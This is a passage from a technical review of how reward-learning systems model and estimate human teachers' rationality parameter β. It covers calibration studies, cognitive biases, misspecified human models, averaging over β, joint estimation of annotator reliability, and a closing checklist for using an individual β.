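When the simulated people were much noisier than the default implied, fitting β reduced regret substantially, and the results were almost as good as with the true β. This held for comparisons, demonstrations and stop commands. When people were more careful than the default implied, the default did about as well as the fitted value. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a system without an accurate estimate should err on the low side. They support this advice with three propositions:

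1. If the person always makes the best choice, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the system assumes.
2. The system becomes more confident as the assumed β increases. At 0 it learns nothing, and as β goes to infinity it rules out every reward function under which the person's choice was not the best.
3. If the person makes a mistake, the probability that the true reward gives to that choice falls exponentially as the assumed β increases.

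The third proposition explains most of the damage from overestimating β. If a teacher picks an option two units worse than the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most 14% when the system assumes β is 1, and at most about 1 in 22,000 when it assumes β is 5. At the higher value, a single mistake can outweigh many good answers, especially when the system has only five answers to learn from.

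The first proposition is too strong. Suppose the true reward gap between A and B is 0.5 and a perfect teacher picks A. With an assumed β of 1, the probability of this answer is 62% if the gap is 0.5 and 73% if the gap is 1. The larger gap has a higher likelihood, so the true reward is not the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Underestimating β can also mislead a system about what a teacher values. Suppose a teacher who never errs answers 90 questions about accuracy and 10 about style. In each question, the summaries differ by one unit of the quality in question, and the teacher picks the better one. The true weights are 0.6 for accuracy and 0.8 for style, and the system knows that their squares add up to 1. If it also knew that the teacher never errs, it would conclude only that both weights are positive. If it instead assumes a β of 1, it has to give accuracy a large weight to explain the 90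 correct answers about it. Its best estimate is 0.98 for accuracy and 0.18 for style, which wrongly ranks accuracy above style.

Ghosal and colleagues drew their questions at random, which makes such an imbalance less likely. But when they measured the error in the inferred rewards instead of regret, the default did worse than the fitted β for careful people too. The advice to err on the low side is reasonable when a system has few answers, a balanced set of questions and no need to know the exact rewards, but it is less convincing otherwise.

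### Choosing whom and what to ask

An estimate of β also affects which questions a system asks. In another set of simulations, Ghosal and colleagues had the system choose between comparisons, demonstrations and stop commands according to how much it expected to learn from each. They found that the best type of feedback depends on β even when a person is equally rational in all three. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β. A noisy demonstrator has many paths to choose from and will often pick one that reveals little, whereas a system can limit a comparison to two options that distinguish the rewards it is considering.

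The researchers then gave the system the right β for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither. In one case, people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stop commands and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1 for everything. Using the right β to choose questions was particularly important here, because a system that used the default underrated comparisons. In a second case, the default was 10, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop commands. The system mostly requested demonstrations, which was sensible, but it treated them as far more reliable than they were. Using the right β to interpret answers mattered more in this case. Underestimating β therefore has a drawback that the earlier simulations could not show, because a system may avoid its most reliable source.

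The most reliable teacher is not always the most useful, because a teacher who never makes mistakes reveals nothing about the size of a gap. The best teacher for measuring a gap of 1 has a β of 2.4, and the best for a gap of 5 has a β of about 0.5, according to the formula for the best calibration question.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in a simulated restaurant recommender that had to learn how much weight people give to cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. The recommender could choose among 21 teachers with β values from 0 to 4, and asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. Choosing the teacher whose answer was expected to improve the estimate most worked better than choosing one at random, always asking the most rational one, or always asking one with a β of 1. With this method, the recommender began with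 more rational teachers, whose answers quickly showed which of two restaurants was better, and moved to less rational ones as it tried to learn how much better.

Barnett and colleagues assume that the system knows every teacher's β, and their proof that its beliefs eventually converge to the true reward depends on this assumption. If the system thinks that a teacher's β is 1 when it is really 0.5, it will infer half the true gap in reward between two options, however many answers it collects.

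### What the study of seven people supports

Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method on the answers of the seven people who took their calibration task. The researchers fitted β to each person's answers for four of the five reward functions and tried to infer the fifth, then repeated this with each reward function held out in turn. This gave 35 trials, which they used to compare the fitted β with the default of 1:

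| Feedback | Did fitting β help? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| System chose between the two | Yes, by the most | 0.0001 |

The p-values overstate the evidence if, as it appears, the test treated all 35 trials as independent. Each person's five trials are likely to resemble one another, because someone who is clumsy in one demonstration will tend to be clumsy in the others. A simple sign test that counted people instead of trials could not give a p-value below 0.016, even if all seven people showed the same effect. The direction of the result for demonstrations is still believable, since it agrees with the simulations and has an obvious cause. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key, so a β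 of 1 was probably too high.

The study therefore gives some support for using different defaults for awkward and easy interfaces. It gives much less support for calibrating β to each person, because Ghosal and colleagues compared each fitted β with 1, not with the average β of the other six people on the same interface. That average might have done just as well, since the interface made demonstrations hard for everyone. The calibration and the test also used the same kind of grid, the same controls and assigned rewards, so the study didn't test whether an estimate carries over to a new task or to a person's own preferences.

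### When a bias looks like noise

The mistakes considered so far were mostly random. People also make systematic mistakes, and a lower β can't correct these. Suppose a teacher has a β of 2 and treats the longer of two summaries as if it were worth 1.5 units more. If summary A is one unit better than summary B, but B is longer, the teacher will pick B 73% of the time.

Now suppose a system calibrates this teacher on pairs that differ by one unit, where the better summary is the longer one in half of the pairs. The teacher is right 99% of the time when the better summary is longer and 27% of the time when it is shorter, or 63% overall. The fitted β is 0.54, the best fit to these pairs for a softmax model without a length bias. When the teacher then picks B over A 73% of the time, the system infers that B is better by 1.9 units. With the teacher's actual β of 2, it would have inferred 0.5 units,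 so fitting β made the error larger.

If the system were told in advance that the gap was exactly one unit, the lower β would at least slow its inference. It would typically need 12 answers instead of about three to reach odds of 20 to 1, though those odds would still favour the wrong summary.

Fitting β can nevertheless help with some biases, as Ghosal and colleagues showed with simulated demonstrators. In every case, the demonstrator chose with a β of 1 according to distorted values:

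| Bias | What the demonstrator did | Fitted β compared with a default of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Gave too little weight to later rewards | Lower regret |
| Extremal | Cared too much about the most intense reward along the way | Lower regret |
| Optimism or pessimism | Misjudged how likely good outcomes were | About the same |

When demonstrators had both myopia and the extremal bias, the average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a system that knew the exact biases. Part of the benefit of fitting β clearly came from no longer overestimating how well these people pursued their rewards. When the researchers lowered the default to 0.5 for myopic demonstrators, it did nearly as well as the fitted value, and when they raised it to 5, it did worse.

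They then examined why the method failed for optimism. The best-fitting β varied more from one reward function to another, so a β calibrated on one was often wrong for another. With very strong optimism or pessimism, no combination of β and reward function described the behaviour well. An experimenter who checked the fit would notice that it was poor, and could discover the variation in β by calibrating with several reward functions.

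Extreme myopia was a more worrying case. β was stable across reward functions and the softmax rule fitted the behaviour closely, but the inferred reward was still worse than with a correct model of the bias. Almost every reward function fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the system could not identify the true one. A teacher could therefore pass every check on β even when the system cannot learn the reward from them using the softmax rule.

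In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had earlier studied a wider range of biases. They simulated people who, for example, overestimated their control over random events, feared losses more than they valued gains, or planned only a few steps ahead. The system started with 64 equally likely reward functions and updated their probabilities using up to 30 observed actions. When it treated a biased person as merely noisy, its final estimate could be less accurate than the equal probabilities it started with. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to plan for. A system that assumes softmax noise infers that the nearby reward is almost as valuable as the larger one.

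Chan and colleagues fixed the noisy model's β at 10 instead of fitting it to the person. Some of the damage may therefore have come from overestimating β, as in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, rather than from ignoring the bias. A fitted value might have kept the system closer to its starting beliefs, but the system still could not have inferred that the person never considered the distant reward.

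Their other results are more encouraging. In many cases, a system given the type of bias but not its exact strength did much better than one that assumed softmax noise. Even the wrong model of short-sightedness helped, such as assuming that people gradually discount the future when they actually ignore everything after a fixed number of steps.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the system models the bias correctly. They simulated drivers who were trying to change lanes and differed in how much they cared about maintaining speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preference, but those who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. With four equally likely preferences, the system typically gave the true one a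 probability of 50% for the three-step driver, 44% for the five-step driver and 25% for the seven-step driver, which is no better than guessing. As with Barnett and colleagues' noisy teachers, the benefit depends on knowing how the mistakes arise, and a driver's planning horizon is no easier to observe than β.

### Whether a nearly correct model is enough

No model of a teacher will be exactly right, and in the worst case even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows this by constructing a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but, under one particular reward function, greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions. If the system happens to observe only actions from that range, the error in its inferred reward can be more than half the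 greatest possible error, however small the difference between the person and the model.

The construction is deliberately perverse, since it places the person's quirk exactly where the data are. Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model.

The error in the model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an observed choice changes as the reward moves away from its most likely value. The condition requires c to be positive for every possible choice. Roughly, if increasing one reward makes an action less attractive, increasing it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation task can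 violate this condition.

The bound is much weaker for careful teachers, because they make so few mistakes that many different gaps explain their answers almost equally well. For comparisons with gaps between 0 and 1, the softmax rule gives a c of 0.20 when β is 1 and 0.0045 when β is 10. The same error in the model could therefore allow about 43 times as much squared error in the reward when β is 10.

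Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate all 10 players together and treated it as the true human. Another system then inferred the pad's position from the program's behaviour. As the researchers changed this system's model of the human from a near-perfect player to the imitation, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. The results showed no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the inferred reward.

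This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the unknown reward was a single number and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the behaviour it was meant to predict. That method was guaranteed to make the model more accurate, but a designer who guesses at people's biases has no such guarantee. Pooling the players also removed the differences between individuals, which a personal β is supposed to capture.

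Skalse and Abate object to the theory as well. They argue that the assumption behind the reassuring result is obscure, and that Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. In their own, more pessimistic analysis, they find that for any choice rule in which probabilities change smoothly with the rewards, including softmax, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. Like the first result of Hong and colleagues, this shows what could happen but gives little evidence of how often it would.

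Skalse and Abate's most relevant objection for β is to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to measure error in the reward. Squared distance can be large between two reward functions that rank everything identically and tiny between two that rank everything in opposite orders. If a system assumes half the true β and infers rewards that are all double their true size, that is a substantial error by Hong and colleagues' measure but no error by Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate's measure is the right one for a system that only has to rank options for one teacher. Hong and colleagues' measure is closer to what matters for a system that weighs the inferred rewards against a cost in dollars, because doubling every reward can change what the system does.

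## Inferring rewards when the rationality parameter is uncertain

A system with an unreliable estimate of a teacher's β still needs a value for the softmax rule. One option is to choose a deliberately low value, since overestimating β usually does more damage than underestimating it, but the system then learns more slowly. Suppose it has to decide whether A is better or worse than B by one unit, and requires odds of 20 to 1 before it acts. If it assumes a β of 0.25, the teacher has to choose A 12 more times than B. If the teacher's β is actually 4, a single answer would have been enough. A low value also makes no difference when the reward model can compensate with larger rewards.

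A β shared by a whole group is easier to estimate than one person's β. With 20 well-chosen answers from each of 20 people, the shared β has a standard error of about 8%, compared with 34% for one person's. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which describes a method for finding the best items with a limited number of human judgements, uses one β for all comparisons and another for all ratings. It leaves separate values for each evaluator to future work because they would add another inference problem.

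But if teachers typically differ by 50%, the shared value is off by about that much for a typical teacher's β, so the individual estimate is still better. Averaging the two, weighted by their precision, reduces the error to about 28%. This advantage shrinks or disappears if the calibration result doesn't apply to teaching. Group averages have also sometimes predicted people's choices as well as individual estimates did.

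### Averaging over β

A system can also avoid choosing one value. It calculates the probability of the teacher's answers for each possible β, weights these probabilities by how plausible each β is, and adds them up. Suppose A is either better or worse than B by one unit, β is equally likely to be 0.25 or 4, and the teacher picks A three times:

| | Probability of three answers for A if β = 0.25 | If β = 4 | Average |
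|---|---|---|---|
| A is better by 1 | 0.178 | 0.947 | 0.562 |
| A is worse by 1 | 0.084 | 0.000006 | 0.042 |

The averages favour the first hypothesis by 13 to 1. If the system instead uses the mean β of 2.125, the odds are exp(3 × 2.125), or 587 to 1.

The difference comes from the possibility that the teacher is careless. A teacher with a β of 0.25 picks the worse option 44% of the time, and does so three times in a row 8% of the time. With the mean β of 2.125, which matches neither possible teacher, three wrong picks in a row happen only 0.1% of the time. Using the mean therefore excludes the most likely explanation for misleading answers, which is that the teacher is careless.

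Averaging also lets the system learn about β from each answer. If the teacher's fourth answer is B, the averaged odds fall from 13:1 to 2:1, because the probability that β is 0.25 rises from 22% to 88%. If the system used the mean β instead, the odds would still be 70:1.

The result still depends on the prior. Three answers for A favour the first hypothesis by only 3.4 to 1 if the system starts out 90% sure that β is 0.25, but by 104 to 1 if it starts out 90% sure that β is 4. The system must also assume something about how β varies. The calculation above assumes the teacher has the same β for all three answers. If β were equally likely to take either value on each question, independently of the others, the odds would be 39 to 1, the same as for a constant β of 1.22.

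Averaging over β instead of using its mean can also change decisions that depend on the size of a reward. Suppose a teacher picks A over B 88% of the time over a long record, so β times the reward gap is 2. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 4 per dollar, A is worth either $2 or $0.50 more than B, which averages $1.25. Dividing 2 by the mean β of 2.5 gives only $0.80. If A costs $1 more than B, the system should choose A, but it would choose B if it used the mean β. This answer also depends on the prior.

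### When a low β means that something is missing

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that maintains a joint probability distribution over rewards and β. In one example, a person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the rewards the robot considers includes distance from the table. The pushes are unlikely under all of these rewards unless β is low. The robot therefore lowers its estimate of β and changes its reward less than it would with a high fixed β.

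This low β is not evidence that the person is careless. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), which predicts where people will walk, had already proposed treating β as a measure of confidence in the robot's model of the person. The same thing could happen when a teacher compares summaries. For example, a teacher might have a β of 2 and value a friendly tone at 1 and brevity at 0.5, while the system has the correct value for brevity but cannot represent tone. If the shorter summary is friendlier in half of the pairs, the teacher picks the shorter one 61% of the time, and the system fits a β of 0.9.

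*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) turns this into a rule. If the estimated β is above a threshold, the robot updates its reward as usual. Otherwise, it stops and tries to learn a new feature from the person. A system that instead gave less weight to teachers with a low β would discount the feedback that could have revealed the missing feature.

The warning is less reliable for flexible reward models. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong reward and a little noise, especially when it can choose from many possible rewards. Their experiments covered only motion planning with a few features.

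### Lowering β for answers that look biased

Horter and colleagues calculate the β for each answer from D, the probability that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, as estimated by a language model acting as a judge:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. For their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. An answer with a D of 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets a β of 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch. While the reward model still rates the two responses equally, the second answer influences it about a twentieth as much as the first.

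They tested this on two sets of questions that psychologists or AI researchers had designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases on 30 biases, and they used 29 of those biases. They reduced each question to a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. In one well-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

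No human teachers took part. To simulate biased ones, the researchers included each question four times, with the biased answer preferred three times and the correct answer once. They trained a reward model on these preferences, used it to train a small language model, and measured how often that model gave the correct answer:

| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 40.9% |
| β = 1 for every answer | 1.8% | 9.9% |
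| β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The trained model's improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant on the BRU test, which had only 21 questions, but it was large and clear on CogBias. Accuracy on CogBias was 82.7% when the biased and correct answers won equally often, and still 53.5% when the biased answer won five times as often. The training did not significantly reduce the model's accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness.

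Constant β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, which is strong evidence against relying on a low β when most teachers share a bias. If β is low for every answer, biased answers are still the majority. Letting β depend only on whether a question tends to provoke bias failed for the same reason, with 9.4% accuracy on BRU. The method worked only when β depended on which answer the teacher gave.

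Because this β is only a weight, it need not describe any possible teacher. Suppose A is better than B by one unit, and the method would use a β of 0.95 if the teacher picked A and 0.05 if the teacher picked B. The softmax rule would then give A a probability of 72% and B 49%. These add up to 121%, so no teacher could choose this way.

The results also depend heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias in CogBias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a constant β. For the four types on which the judge was close to guessing, it was at most one point higher. The researchers also used 20 examples of each CogBias bias, labelled by people who knew the right answers, to find the biases that the judge systematically got wrong, and reversed its scores for them. They compared their method only with constant and random values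 of β, so we can't tell whether the simulated teachers' answers added anything to the judge's scores.

Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for the Linda problem, where probability theory determines the right answer, but less so for many ordinary preferences. For example, someone halfway through an evening course may prefer advice to finish it over advice to quit. A judge might flag this as the sunk cost fallacy, but the person may value finishing what they start, and the choice alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. A system that discounts such answers should at least show teachers which ones it has discounted.

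### A β that depends on expertise

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on both the teacher and the question. Their four simulated teachers compared short clips of a simulated robot. Each teacher's β was close to 1 when both clips showed the kind of situation that the teacher specialised in, and it fell along a bell curve for less familiar clips. The table shows the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

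| How the system chose teachers and questions | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 396 (338) | 259 (186) |
| Teacher with the highest β for the question | 756 (334) | 890 (95) |
| Highest β, and only similar clips | 580 (262) | 950 (21) |
| Highest β, balancing similarity against informativeness | 794 (196) | 939 (71) |

Choosing the right expert clearly helped with walking. For the pole, the runs varied so much that the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The researchers tried similar clips because no teacher is an expert on a comparison that spans two specialities.

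In these experiments, the system knew every teacher's β for every question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that nobody has this information about real people, and their preliminary attempts suggested it would be difficult to estimate. If a teacher needs a separate β for each of five topics, calibrating them to a 10% standard error would also require about 1,150 answers, instead of 230 for a single β.

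*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues that learns a context-dependent β for each annotator along with the reward. The method still needs a set of trusted labels to choose between versions of the trained model.

### Estimating reliability and rewards together

When many people judge the same items, a system can estimate their reliability without a calibration task. It does so roughly as follows:

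1. Guess the rewards and each person's β.
2. Update each person's β according to how well their answers fit the current rewards.
3. Update the rewards, giving more weight to people with a higher β.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a version of this procedure that also allows a negative β for people who tend to pick the worse option. It fixes the scale by convention, so each β has meaning only in comparison with other people's. They tested it on two datasets with known right answers, and measured how often the inferred rewards put a pair of items in the right order:

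| Task | Comparisons per person | Same β for everyone | Separate β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two faces is older? | 61 | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Which of two passages is harder to read? | 19 | 68.0% | 69.6% |

These gains are small. In the face dataset, this may be partly because its creators had already removed people who failed easy test questions. The gains were much larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who answered at random, always picked the same side or deliberately chose wrongly. Joint estimation is useful for finding people whose answers are worthless, but these results give little evidence that it can make fine distinctions between ordinary workers.

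Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the same idea to language models. They estimated both the right answers and how often each annotator gave them, and gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. With the MultiPref dataset, this raised a Llama model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model from 35.6% to 38.3%, after correcting for answer length.

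A second dataset, HelpSteer2, did not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of answers as if it were a person. The win rate rose by about as much, from 28.8% to 31.8%. Huang and colleagues found systematic differences between the positions, but the gain can't come from knowing how reliable each individual was, because positions don't correspond to individual annotators. Some of the gain may come from leaving out contested pairs. On MultiPref, their method classed 29% of pairs as ties and excluded them, compared with 12% for a simple vote.

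Estimates for people who gave few answers depend mostly on the method. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to annotators with very few labels. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotions, avoids such scores by treating new annotators as reliable until there is evidence otherwise. Its prior has a mean of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes the result as an estimate that depends on the task and the model, not an independent measure of accuracy. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgements, fits a slope for each annotator to reduce noise in the scores, then leaves the slopes out of its final calculation. This is sensible because the slopes are too uncertain to report as facts about the annotators.

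A more basic problem with joint estimation is that it estimates people's rationality from their agreement with others. Hosseini and colleagues' method learns a "trust" value for each teacher that acts like β and can be negative. Choices alone can't determine the sign of these values, so the method relies on most teachers being right. In simulations with three reliable teachers and one who always preferred the worse option, it found the right direction in all 200 runs. When those numbers were reversed, so that only one teacher was reliable, it never found the right direction.

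If the minority has different values, this procedure can ignore its preferences or even reverse them. Suppose eight teachers prefer detailed answers and two prefer short ones. A method that allows negative rationality values may treat the two as consistently wrong and count each of their votes for a short answer as evidence for a detailed one. Hosseini and colleagues warn about this themselves. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead learns several reward functions that together reproduce the disagreement. Zhang et al. (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that standard reward models fail to account for differences between annotators.

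None of this helps a system with a single teacher, because there are no other teachers to compare their answers with. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, divide every trust value by the largest one, so a lone teacher would get a value of 1 or −1 whatever they answered.

### A checklist for using an individual β

Researchers have not agreed on thresholds for these checks. Several of the stopping rules below therefore compare the individual estimate with a group average, which the system would probably use otherwise.

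| What to measure | What to report | Stop using an individual β if |
|---|---|---|
| A known reward difference that fixes the scale | The units of β, such as per point or per dollar | No such difference exists, so the answers reveal only β × reward |
| Whether the teacher understands the assigned rewards, using separate questions | The instructions and the share of right answers | The teacher applies a different rule from the intended one |
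| Choices at several reward gaps | Answers and mistakes at each gap, and a 95% range for β | The teacher makes no mistakes, or the range is as wide as the spread between teachers |
| β for easy and hard questions, and for pairs where a likely bias helps or hurts | Each β with its range | The values differ by more than measurement error can explain |
| Recovery from simulated answers, including a few random ones | The fitting method and the typical error at each true β | The error near this teacher's β is as large as the spread between teachers |
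| A second session on another day | Both estimates, and any change in the group's average | The first estimate predicts the second session's choices no better than the group average |
| Choices in a task that resembles teaching but has known rewards | Prediction accuracy with the individual β and with the group average | The individual β predicts no better |
| How well any available reward explains the teacher's real answers | The fit in calibration and in teaching | The fit is much worse in teaching, which may mean that a feature is missing |
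| The system's decision at both ends of the range for β | Every decision that changes | An important decision changes |

When a system stops trying to estimate β, its next step depends on why it stopped. If nothing fixes the scale of the reward, setting β to 1 is good enough for ranking one teacher's options, as long as that teacher is equally consistent throughout. If the estimate is imprecise or doesn't carry over, the system can average over the values of β found in similar people doing a similar task. If the cause is a systematic bias or a missing feature, the system needs a better model of the teacher, because no value of β will correct the inferred reward.
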